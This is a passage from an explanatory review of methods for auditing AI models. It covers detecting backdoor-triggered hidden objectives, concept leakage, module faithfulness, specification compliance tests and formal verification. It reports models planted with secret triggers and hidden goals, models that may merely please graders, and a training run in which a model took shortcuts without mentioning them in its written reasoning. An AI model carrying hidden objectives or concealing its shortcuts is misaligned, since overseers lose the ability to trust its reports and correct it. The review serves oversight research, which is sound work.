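In the main experiment, each model was fine-tuned to mention a particular topic, such as basketball, only if the prompt began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 such models and tested it on 100 others by asking "What topic were you trained on?" A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For one version of Qwen, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter, 1.21 without it, and 1.38 when the model was asked 20 ordinary questions. The method also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

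This is one of the best results for auditing a fine-tuned model without knowing its trigger. But an adapter that could name hidden topics scored only 1.25 on models that had been taught a news story, and an adapter trained on news stories did just as badly on hidden topics. So an auditor would have to know roughly what kind of secret to expect, or train the adapter on a much wider range of secrets.

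Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to reveal the secret code, but these adapters failed on all 100 test models for each of the five language models they tried. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model may need only to produce a version of its hidden behaviour to describe it, while finding the code that triggers it requires working backwards through whatever detects the code. An auditor could therefore learn what the hidden behaviour is without learning what triggers it.

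It is also unclear whether this counts as reading weights. The fine-tuned model has to run to answer, so the adapter may have learned to interpret the model's activations. Goel and colleagues leave this open. Other methods also combine weights and activations. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one that extracts the strongest directions from a weight difference, then looks for prompts whose activations point the same way. According to the paper, research on weight differences and activation differences had developed separately, and nobody had compared the two.

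### Comparing a model with its peers

Sometimes the auditor has no earlier version of the model. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare its activations with those of other companies' models instead. They train a shared list of 65,536 features, the atlas, on four language models. For a new model, they then calculate

residual = h − Dz

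Here h is the new model's activations on some text, z is the strength of each atlas feature on the same text, and D is a fitted array that translates z into the new model's activations. The residual is the part of h that the atlas cannot reproduce, and a second, smaller set of features describes it.

Wu and Che used adapters to plant three objectives in versions of Mistral and Qwen, two open language models. One was to promote a fictional dessert brand, and another was to argue for Ptolemy's astronomy. When they ranked the features of the residual, the feature matching the planted objective came first in every run. On Mistral, the best-matching features from two existing methods ranked 9th and 12th. Suppressing the leading features during generation reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none.

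These results are less impressive as a test of discovering hidden objectives. The researchers collected activations from conversations in which the model was already showing its objective, then ranked features by how much more active they were there than in ordinary conversations. An auditor who could collect such conversations would already have noticed the behaviour. The method is more useful for finding what inside the model produces a known behaviour.

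What counts as normal in the atlas also depends on its four reference models. If all four flatter people, flattery becomes part of the atlas and the residual may not show it. Flattery would still be a fault under a behaviour document that prohibits it.

### Planted and natural objectives

Almost all of this evidence comes from objectives that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than objectives that develop during ordinary training. Minder and colleagues gave the main reason in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). The average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's could reveal what the fine-tuning was about, even when measured over the first few tokens of unrelated text. A natural objective might be spread more widely through the model and leave no such trace. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their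 test models may be too easy to audit for this reason.

In the radiotherapy study, Nusrat and Nusrat's first four networks had an accidental fault as well as the planted one. They wrongly sent to automated planning about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure. Claude found the planted fault in all four networks but did not report the accidental one in any of them.

One reply is that researchers can make planted objectives more realistic. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, gave medical biases to a language model, such as a tendency to recommend low doses for Asian patients. Training the bias in often damaged the model's other abilities, so they blended the result with the original:

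W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ is the original model's weights, W₁ is the biased model's, and q is the share taken from the biased model. In one example, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias just as strong and moved the model's medical accuracy back towards the original's.

More realistic models were not always harder to audit. Models with the racial bias showed more signs of it in their activations when they kept more of their medical accuracy, while models with a gender bias showed fewer signs when they kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they are evidence that planted objectives are not always easier to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) similarly found that results depend strongly on how researchers trained the test model.

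Another reply is that tests on planted objectives can at least rule out bad tools. If a method cannot find a behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model, it seems unlikely to find a subtler one that nobody intended. Wang and colleagues' results weaken this reasonable argument a little, because clumsy training can damage a model so much that a useful tool fails on it, even though the tool might work on a less damaged model.

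The best reply would be to find objectives that nobody planted, and Wu and Che offer a possible example. The residual for an unmodified version of Qwen 2.5 included features about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law and order. On a set of questions about social issues, Qwen framed every answer around public order instead of individual rights. Suppressing these features reduced that share to 42% and left its answers about mathematics and cooking essentially unchanged. Wu and Che note that the finding is relative to their four reference models, all trained in the West. The pattern may also be a habit of phrasing rather than an objective, and because nobody planted it, there is no answer key to settle which it is.

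## Whether declared structure matches what a model has learned

Audits of weights and behaviour often miss a model's objective, so an auditor might prefer a description from the developers. Researchers have tested whether such descriptions match trained models, looking at both named parts of networks and documents about behaviour.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model decides in two steps. One network turns the input into values for a list of concepts that people have named, and a second, usually much simpler network makes the decision from those values. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes this roughly as

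ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, ĉ is the list of predicted concept values and ŷ is the decision. A bird classifier might first predict whether the bird has a red wing and a long beak, then use those predictions to name the species. If the beak prediction is wrong, a user can correct it and rerun the second step.

Designers often train the first network on labelled examples of each concept, so the concepts' names have some basis. But a concept's value can also carry information not covered by its name, which researchers call leakage.

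Suppose a bank trains a model with one concept, "high income", whose true value is 1 or 0. The model learns from past decisions, in which the bank lent only to people who had a high income and lived in a rich postcode. The four combinations of income and postcode are equally common among applicants.

| Applicant | True value of "high income" | Model's value | Decision (approve above 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
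| High income, rich postcode | 1 | 0.9 | Approve |
| High income, poor postcode | 1 | 0.7 | Refuse |
| Low income, rich postcode | 0 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| Low income, poor postcode | 0 | 0.1 | Refuse |

If an auditor rounds the model's values to 0 or 1, the concept is right for every applicant. But the decision depends on the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, which comes from the postcode. An auditor who trusted the label would conclude that the bank lends on income alone.

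An auditor can expose the problem by replacing the second applicant's concept value of 0.7 with the true value of 1. The model then approves the loan, even though it had already classified this applicant's income correctly.

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, a set of tests for these models, measure the leakage of a concept as

leakage = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y))

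H(y) is the uncertainty about the decision y before anyone looks at the concept. I(c, y) is how much of that uncertainty the concept's true value removes, and I(ĉ, y) is how much the model's value removes. In the bank's case, H(y) is 0.81 bits. The true value removes 0.31 bits, or 38% of the uncertainty, and the model's value removes all 0.81 bits. The leakage is therefore 1 − 0.38 = 0.62.

Measured leakage is usually less severe. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on a leakage score averaged over each model's concepts. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two variants with richer representations of each concept scored 0.098 and 0.108. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a model with many concepts could leak more in total than its average suggests.

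The fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score can therefore mean that a model hardly uses its declared structure.

Leakage is hard to notice because it does not make a model's answers worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes an image classifier that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helped it give the correct answer, "male". One way to find such cases is to give the second network only concepts that should be irrelevant to the answer. If it still predicts the answer well, those concepts encode information other than what their names describe.

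One fix is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the second step. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) credits this design to earlier work from 2022. In the bank's model, rounding would make the first two applicants identical in the second step. The concept could still carry information about postcodes, but only by sometimes being wrong about income, and an ordinary accuracy test could detect those errors.

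Alshami and colleagues confirm that unrounded concepts leak more than rounded ones, but find that models with rounded concepts are harder to train and often perform worse. Some designers instead add a path that bypasses the concepts. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), such models can lose a lot of accuracy when they must rely on their concepts alone. A short list of named concepts may leave out information the task requires.

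A model can also predict a concept correctly for the wrong reason. Alshami and colleagues checked whether the parts of an image that each concept prediction depended on contained the named feature. The match was consistently weak, even in models that predicted both concepts and answers accurately.

### Modules that did not do their named jobs

Larger parts of a network can have misleading names too. A neural module network, a design introduced in 2016, answers a question by running a readable program in which each step is a small neural network. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues tested whether these steps did what their names suggested.

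In one task, the network had to decide whether a sentence was true of two photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the program was

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The "find" module should locate every dog, "filter" should keep the black ones, and the last step should check that the two counts are equal. The researchers supplied a program for each sentence, but in the basic version they trained the network only on whether its final answer was right.

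To see what the modules had learned, the researchers had people mark the objects that each module should have selected in 536 examples. They scored the modules with F1, which is high only if a module selects most of the right objects and few wrong ones. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the modules could choose only from objects that another program had proposed.

| Version of the network | Correct answers | F1 of the modules |
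|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counting module that cannot see the image | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small counting module, with "find" and "filter" trained on labelled objects first | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| As above, with each module seeing only its own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate version was the least faithful to its program. Its counting module had access to the photographs, so it could do the finding and filtering itself. In one example, "find" produced meaningless probabilities for most of the objects, but the final count of three was still correct.

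Language models represent each word in the context of the words around it, so the representation of "car" in "red car" may already include redness. The "find" module could then select only red cars, leaving nothing for "filter" to remove. The last fix in the table prevents this by hiding the other words.

Together, the fixes raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.47, still only about half of the possible maximum, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Scores also varied widely between objects. The "find" module averaged 0.71 for dogs, which were common in the data, and 0.05 for safety pins. An auditor who checked the module only on dogs would have been far too confident that its name described what it did.

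Subramanian and colleagues found similar problems in networks that answered questions about written passages. Adding a module that could skip the program and answer directly raised the performance score from 60.8 to 63.5 but made the other modules less faithful. Directly supervising the outputs of some modules during training made them more faithful without hurting performance.

Supervising the modules also helped the network with new kinds of question. When the researchers trained the network on questions about maximums and tested it on questions about minimums, this supervision raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. On the photograph task, however, the least faithful network tended to generalise best, so auditors cannot treat good performance on new problems as proof that a network follows its program.

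These networks are old, but the cause of the problem is still relevant. If training rewards only the final answer, a part won't necessarily learn the job it is named for unless that is the easiest way to get the answer.

### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

The best current case for declared structure comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds concepts into language models from the start of training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how the company made its main model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights.

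Guide Labs used a language model to tag 44 million short passages of text, which produced 14 million different tags. It grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts and gave each a label, a description and a list of characteristic words. It then trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages. Most of the concepts are topics, but some describe tone and other features.

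Before Steerling predicts a piece of text, it splits its internal state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The part k comes from the named concepts. The part u comes from 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model develops during training, and ε is whatever remains. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so the score for a possible word y is also a sum:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the list of weights for that word. The parts k and u are sums over individual concepts, so an auditor can calculate exactly how much each one contributed. In one example, a user asks about putting all their savings into one stock. The largest contributions to part of the answer come from "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

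The three parts always add up to h, so splitting the state does not by itself stop any information from reaching the output. How much an auditor can learn from the names depends on whether training made the named concepts important and kept them matched to their labels.

The labels say only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage. The model estimates a probability for each piece of text, and training compares the label with the combined probability

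1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If a passage has three pieces with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the combined probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Other parts of the training encourage the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones leave out.

The Guide Labs paper illustrates leakage with a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. An auditor could calculate this concept's effect on the output correctly but misunderstand what it represents. To discourage leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's concept values with the correct labels during training, so the final layer could not always rely on extra information in those values.

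When the researchers gradually stopped replacing the values in a smaller model, it did just as well on language tasks. But a rating of how well its concepts matched their names stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when they kept replacing values half the time. An auditor could not have told from performance alone which model had the more accurate labels.

### How well the names fit

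Guide Labs checked its concept labels in two ways. First, it showed people the characteristic words for 100 concepts without the labels. They recognised a concept in 55% of their responses, were unsure in 27% and found the words incoherent in 17%. Second, in a blind comparison of labels for 34 concepts, people rated the company's labels 3.98 out of 5 on average, labels written by other people 3.50, and labels taken from related concepts 2.72 or less.

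That study supports the list of concepts, but not necessarily the trained model's use of them. To check the model, Guide Labs found the words that each concept made most likely and asked a language model to rate how well they matched the concept's label and description. Steerling averaged 3.77 out of 5. A "sports" concept that also carried information about gender could still get a high rating, because the words it made most likely might all be about sport.

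Changing a concept and observing the output is a stronger test. The researchers added concepts to Steerling's internal state as it generated text, and a language model rated how strongly each concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. The average was 0.03 without the change and 1.07 with it. At that stage, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Further training, which included training the model to respond to such changes, raised the average to 1.25. Most of the concepts therefore seem able to produce what their names describe, although they may also have other effects.

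Guide Labs trained models of many sizes with and without named concepts, and the penalty for adding the concepts did not grow as computation increased. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that all four of its measures of interpretability improved with more computation: how accurately the model detected concepts, how well the concepts matched their names, how much they contributed to predictions, and how little the named and unnamed ones overlapped.

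The trends are noisy, however. Those from the smaller models predicted a rating of 3.87 for the names and a contribution of 91.9% from concepts, but Steerling came in slightly lower, at 3.77 and 87.6%. More training did not always help either, as the rating for the names peaked near 4 in the first third of the main training run and then fell.

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with 60.0% for LLaMA3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Both of those models used more computation, but they date from 2024. It is still an extrapolation to say the approach would work for the most capable models.

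### What bypasses the named concepts

The figure of 87.6% is easy to misread. It is the average of

(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

so it counts both named and unnamed concepts. If the named concepts contributed 2 to a word's score, the unnamed ones 5 and the remainder 1, the result would be 7/8, or 87.5%. But the named concepts would account for only 2/8, or 25%. At least 12.4% of Steerling's predictions, by this measure, bypass the named concepts, and the true share could be much higher.

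Some of the unnamed concepts can still be interpreted. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) labels several by looking at the words they promote. One represents British spelling, and another represents "you" in six languages. But people chose these labels after training, as they do for features found in ordinary models, so the labels were not part of the declared structure. By Guide Labs' measure, unnamed concepts were somewhat less coherent than named ones.

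The remainder ε has no labels. An earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), omitted it and sent every prediction through concepts. Guide Labs later found that training a smaller model without the remainder clearly hurt its abilities, so Steerling keeps it. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), removing the remainder from the finished model has only a small effect on several tests. This suggests that the model doesn't rely mainly on the remainder for those tasks, but the remainder could still matter for rare behaviour that the tests don't cover.

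Even if every concept were named perfectly, much of an alignment audit would remain. The calculation covers only the last step, from concepts to words, and does not explain how the earlier layers determine which concepts activate. If a model that gives financial advice had a secret loyalty to one company, its answers might still come from the concept named "Investing and Capital Markets", and that name would not reveal the loyalty.

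### Measuring compliance with behaviour documents

A behaviour document doesn't describe a model's internal parts, so auditors usually check whether the model follows it by testing the model's answers. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers this way. They extracted more than 100 statements about behaviour from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, generated prompts to test each statement and had language models judge the answers.

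Their minimum standard was that a developer's models should satisfy the developer's own document when judged by another of its models. This test is lenient because two models from one company may misread a clause in the same way. They still found systematic inconsistencies, with compliance gaps of up to 20% between providers.

The document itself may cause some failures. For example, a document might require a model to assume users have good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous details. If someone asks how a poison works, the model may have to break one clause to follow the other. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated many scenarios that forced a choice between two reasonable values, then ran these scenarios on 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

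The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers also tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Cases where all five violated it were 5 to 13 times as common when the models had disagreed strongly as when they had not. Many of the difficult scenarios exposed contradictions or vague wording in the spec. The language models that judged compliance agreed with each other only moderately, so any compliance score depends partly on how the judge interprets the text.

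Both studies used models from 2025, and newer models may follow their documents more closely. But a better score would still describe behaviour under particular conditions. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a system in use as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is the surrounding software and instructions, and C is the setting, including the users and any oversight. They imagine two medical systems that use the same model. One passes on the model's first answer about a drug interaction, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's allergies and medications first. A test of the model alone can't show which system is safer.

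A further test with three leading models and four sets of surrounding instructions produced 180 conversations. Instructions meant to help users check an answer raised one model's score to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. A model's compliance in a developer's tests may therefore be a poor guide to its compliance in someone else's product.

### Why compliance leaves the objective open

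A model that follows its document in every test may still have learned only to give answers that graders like. Bayes' rule shows how much the results should change an auditor's mind:

odds after testing = odds before testing × P(results if it follows the document) / P(results if it pleases graders)

If both objectives would lead to a pass on every test, the odds between them stay the same no matter how many tests the model passes. If a model that pleases graders would fail one test in a hundred, a thousand passes in a row would multiply the odds in favor of the other objective by 1/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 23,000. The useful tests are those in which the two objectives lead to different answers.

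Moving the coin in CoinRun tested whether the agent had learned to seek the coin or just to move right. To test a chatbot in a similar way, an auditor could ask questions on which graders are known to make mistakes, as Anthropic did in its auditing game. But the auditor has to think of the rival objective first, and a document that describes only the intended one may not help with that.

Failures also do not show whether a model has learned what its specification declares. A model may break a clause because the text is ambiguous, because it cannot comply or because it has a different objective, and a compliance score does not distinguish these causes.

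### When training changes the description

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can treat this text as the model's description of what it is doing. Training can accidentally put pressure on that description. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

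Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Much of the apparent improvement was a change in what the model wrote about its behaviour. An auditor who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts might have reported that the training had worked.

Google cites this case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The case shows that training a description to look better can make it less accurate. The same could happen to concept labels or answers about a behaviour document if developers reward reassuring descriptions without checking the behaviour behind them. The case does not show that the model intended to deceive anyone, because training could have made the model less likely to discuss shortcuts openly without giving it a goal of hiding them.

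### The reply from supporters of specifications

Supporters of specifications can reply that this evidence is a reason to enforce declared structure rather than abandon it, because most of these failures involve labels that nobody enforced. Subramanian and colleagues' basic network received no reward for finding dogs, and the bank's concept could take any value between 0 and 1. The labels became more accurate once designers rounded the concept values or stopped the counting module from seeing the image.

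This is a good reply, but its strength depends on what a design enforces. Steerling's architecture guarantees that each named concept makes exactly the contribution an auditor calculates, but training only encourages "sports" to mean sports and nothing else. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* itself treats accurate calculations and accurate names as separate conditions. Rounding similarly limits how much information a concept can carry but does not ensure that the model got the value from the right part of the image.

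The reply is weakest for behaviour documents. A company can filter out answers that break a clause, but such a filter, like McCann's checks on proposed actions, does not control the model's goals.

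## Tying a specification to weights by construction or proof

An auditor could rely on a specification much more safely if the weights were guaranteed to obey it. Researchers have tried to guarantee this by building weights directly from a specification or by proving that trained weights satisfy one. Rebuilding a model from a short description and comparing the copy with the original provides weaker evidence.

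### Compiling programs into transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns readable programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language in which each variable holds one value for every position in a text. One example calculates, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", it marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

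Tracr breaks such a program into operations and works out every value each variable could take. It turns operations on a single position into neurons, and operations that move information between positions into attention. It then arranges these pieces in layers and writes out the weights. Each variable gets its own place in the network's internal state. In this example, the state has 14 numbers for each position. Twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the running share.

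The annotation "this number is the share of x's so far" is therefore true by construction. Lindner and colleagues wanted such networks mainly as test cases, because researchers can compare an interpretability tool's output with a mechanism they already know. But giving each variable its own place takes a lot of space. When they used training to compress compiled networks into a smaller internal state, the less important variables began to overlap, so one number no longer stood for one variable.

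Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used Tracr to compile about 533,000 random programs into transformer weights, then trained another model to recover each program from its weights. On 1,000 new programs, 26% of the recovered programs matched the original exactly and 73% gave the same outputs. In one pair that did not match exactly, one program took a number's absolute value and the other replaced negative numbers with 0, but the outputs were the same because the number was never negative.

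The decompiler works on weights that are mostly zeros and neatly arranged, but ordinary training produces dense, disorderly ones. It was also about 1,000 times as large as the networks it could decompile. The recovered programs are not very readable either, and Thurnherr and Riesen note that a person may need several minutes to work out what 5 to 12 lines of RASP do.

### Networks that a language model writes

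Tracr needs someone to write the program in RASP. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead had a language model write networks from rules in plain language. Astra had written the Breakout network in much the same way, and other models later translated that network back into code. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that 12 of their 15 networks are exact for every input in a stated range. These 12 include networks that find the weekday of a date, check a completed Sudoku and detect check in chess. Another network calculates US income tax to within $1.90 of the right amount. The other two interpret noisy signals, so they have no exact answer to match.

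One of the 12, the day-of-week network, needed a correction first. The language model had to supply a constant and wrote 4 from memory instead of 5, so the network's answer was one day off for every date from 1600 to 2399. With the constant changed to 5, a check of all those dates finds no errors. The specification was already correct, so an auditor who read only the specification would have been wrong about the first version's output for every date.

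Ordinary training on correct examples also failed on this task. Networks trained on dates from 1900 to 2099 did almost perfectly on other dates from those two centuries. In the remaining centuries they got only 6.7% to 15.4% of dates right, while guessing would get 14.3%. Like the CoinRun agents, they had learned something that worked only on cases like the training examples. Building the weights from the rule avoids this problem, because training can produce any of the rules that fit the examples equally well.

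To check that the language model was not just recalling familiar answers, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 new specifications with random details, such as calendars with invented week lengths. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a network for each one without being allowed to run it. The researchers certified 25 of the first attempts as exact. The other five, which calculate taxes under made-up schedules, were off by at most 11 cents when tested on every whole-dollar income up to $2 million. The open model Qwen3.8-27B passed on 23 of the 30, and on 25 when it had more time to think and could correct code that crashed.

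### When a finite check is a proof

A network that passes a check of every input on one computer could still fail on another that adds the same numbers in a different order, because computers round numbers. Many networks use the float32 format, which can store every whole number exactly only up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. Adding 1 gives 16,777,217, which float32 rounds back down to 16,777,216. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 therefore comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, and to 1 if it subtracts first.

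Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every unit in the network satisfies

|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |b| ≤ 2²⁴

for every input in the stated range. Here the x's are the numbers going into the unit, the w's are its weights and b is its bias. All of them must be whole numbers, or short binary fractions such as 0.25 that the researchers can rescale to whole numbers. No partial sum can then exceed 2²⁴, so the computer never has to round. Running each input once settles the result for every order of addition.

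The original loan network meets this condition easily. If incomes and debts are whole dollars up to 1,000,000, the sum for any unit is at most 2,000,000. A postcode weight of 0.3 would violate the condition, because 0.3 has no exact binary form. An auditor would then have to bound the rounding error, as the researchers did for their tax networks.

Sometimes there are too many inputs to run individually. For the 10¹⁶ possible sixteen-digit card numbers, the researchers worked through the digits one at a time and tracked only the distinct states the calculation could reach. There were 145 such states, and the check took 0.1 seconds. Random testing is less reliable. When the researchers changed single weights, tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network inexact.

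A proof can also show where a network stops working. One of the networks finds the shortest distance from a starting point to every place on a map. It gives the starting point a score of 4,096 and passes scores along each road, subtracting the road's length. Each place keeps the highest score it receives, and the network subtracts that score from 4,096 to get the distance. Scores cannot fall below 0, so the network outputs a distance of 4,096 for every place farther away than that.

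This network had passed every test on maps with up to 200 places. The researchers predicted from the proof that, on a line of roads each of length 5, it would first fail at the 820th place, 4,100 from the start, and it did. The guarantee also depends on the number format. In the 16-bit formats that engineers often use to save time, the network is wrong after a single road of length 5, because those formats cannot store 4,091.

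### Proving properties of trained networks

An auditor who already has a trained network can try to prove something about it. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the problem as

for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))

where f is the network, P is a condition on its input and Q is a condition on its output. For the loan network, P could be "debt exceeds income" and Q could be "the output is 0 or less", so that the bank refuses. A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample. If the network uses the postcode score, the verifier could find an applicant with an income of 4, a debt of 5 and a postcode score of 5. Nobody would need to suspect the postcode beforehand.

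Many verifiers calculate with ranges to prove that there is no counterexample. Suppose the bank wants to know whether the original loan network approves everyone with an income from 6 to 8 and a debt from 1 to 3. The first hidden unit must output between 6 − 3 = 3 and 8 − 1 = 7. The second computes a value between −7 and −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is between 3 and 7, so the bank approves all of these applicants, including infinitely many with fractional incomes. When the ranges are too wide to settle a question, the verifier can split them and try again.

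Such properties are easy to write when the inputs are measurements. The field's oldest benchmark is a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, using five measurements such as the distance and angle of another aircraft. The engineers who designed the system wrote nine properties for it, including that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

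Sometimes a proof can even cover what a network is for. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, proved that a simulated car steered by a network never leaves the road. The road is 6 units wide, the crosswind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the car's position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. From these assumptions, they worked out that the car stays on the road if

|f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

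whenever x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25. Here x is the latest sensor reading, y is the one before it and f(x, y) is the change the network makes to the car's sideways velocity. A verifier proved this property for a network with over 20,000 nodes, and a separate proof-checking program handled the argument about the car. The researchers concede that the network is far larger than such a simple task requires. The proof also depends on a mathematical model of the car, the wind and the road, and nobody has a comparable model of the people who talk to a chatbot.

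*Vehicle* also addresses the problem of labels that go out of date. It lets people write a property in a readable language and ties the proof of that property to a fingerprint of the network's file. If a developer retrains the network, the fingerprint changes and the old proof no longer counts. Even a harmless change would invalidate the proof, so swapping the loan network's two hidden units would require running it again.

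The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for properties, had no direct way to express some ordinary requirements, such as "raising income never turns an approval into a refusal", which compares two runs of one network. A version released in 2026 has one, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

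### Why "honest" is hard to verify

Verifying that a chatbot is honest would require a formula Q that separates honest answers from dishonest ones. The formula could refer only to the network's outputs, which are scores for possible pieces of text. But whether "the shop is open" is an honest answer depends on which shop the user means and on what the model has reason to believe. Whether an answer is harmless depends partly on what the user does with it.

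P is also difficult to specify. It should cover the inputs that a network will meet in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that these usually have no precise mathematical definition. Researchers often settle for small regions around known examples, such as every image that differs slightly from a given photograph. This works less well for text, because a small change, such as adding "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning. A verifier also works with the numbers that represent a sentence, and a proof about nearby numbers may not cover sentences with similar meanings. Cordeiro and colleagues call this kind of mismatch between real objects and a network's inputs the "embedding gap".

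One way around the problem is to have a second network judge the first network's output. In a benchmark from the 2026 competition, one network draws road scenes with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second estimates the distance in the drawing. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. In principle, researchers could prove in the same way that a judge model always rates a chatbot's answers as honest. But the proof would cover only the ratings, so a chatbot that had learned only to get good ratings would pass even if its answers were dishonest.

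Size is another obstacle. The networks in the competition had up to 138 million weights. The largest classifies photographs, and the properties to be verified concern small changes to the pixels of particular images. The benchmark for vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, uses networks with 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Its designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The language model in *AuditBench* has 70 billion weights, over 900,000 times as many as any of these vision transformers. The competition also includes a benchmark for classifying sentences, but its network has about 4,000 weights and 30 inputs.

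Rounding affects these proofs too. Many verifiers analyse an ideal network that never rounds, which can differ slightly from the one a company runs. In 2026 the competition's organisers gave full points for counterexamples whose outputs missed the required limit by no more than 0.0001, but did not treat them as refuting another tool's proof. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided the issue because their networks mostly use small whole numbers as weights, which ordinary training would not produce.

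### Rebuilding a model from 200 words

Even without a formal property, an auditor can test whether a description contains enough information to reproduce a model. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had Claude Opus 5.5 write small transformers without any training. The transformers covered thirteen algorithmic tasks, such as multiplication and sorting, and four language tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative.

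Claude then described the best model for each task in at most 200 words, and fresh sessions rebuilt the model from the task and that description. Control sessions received only the task.

| Measure | Rebuilt with the description | Built without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on algorithmic tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Number of weights compared with the original, algorithmic tasks | 1.74 times | 2,043 times |
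| Correlation with the original's predictions, language tasks | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The control sessions also achieved perfect scores on the algorithmic tasks, so those scores are not evidence that the descriptions were good. Model size is more informative, because sessions with a description produced models about as compact as the very small originals, while the control sessions usually produced much larger ones. On the language tasks, the rebuilt models lost about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on average, but they resembled the originals more closely than the control models did.

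These models were unusually easy to describe because Claude was instructed to make them understandable. The best model for judging sentences as positive or negative relies on 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule for words like "not". On another language task, recognising paraphrases, Claude's models did worse than always giving the most common answer.

A good copy can also leave out what an auditor is looking for. Suppose someone describes the loan network with the postcode score as "approves applicants whose income exceeds their debt". With incomes and debts spread evenly between 0 and 10, a network rebuilt from this description would agree with the original on about 93% of applicants but would ignore postcodes. If the hidden rule were a backdoor with a rare trigger, the copy could match the original on every test.

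### Whether the specification captures the intent

Even a perfect proof that a network meets its specification cannot show that the specification is what people wanted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that their method would certify an outdated tax schedule as readily as a current one. The figures for their own 2024 tax network had come from memory, and no proof about the network could confirm them, so the researchers had to check them against the tax authority's announcement.

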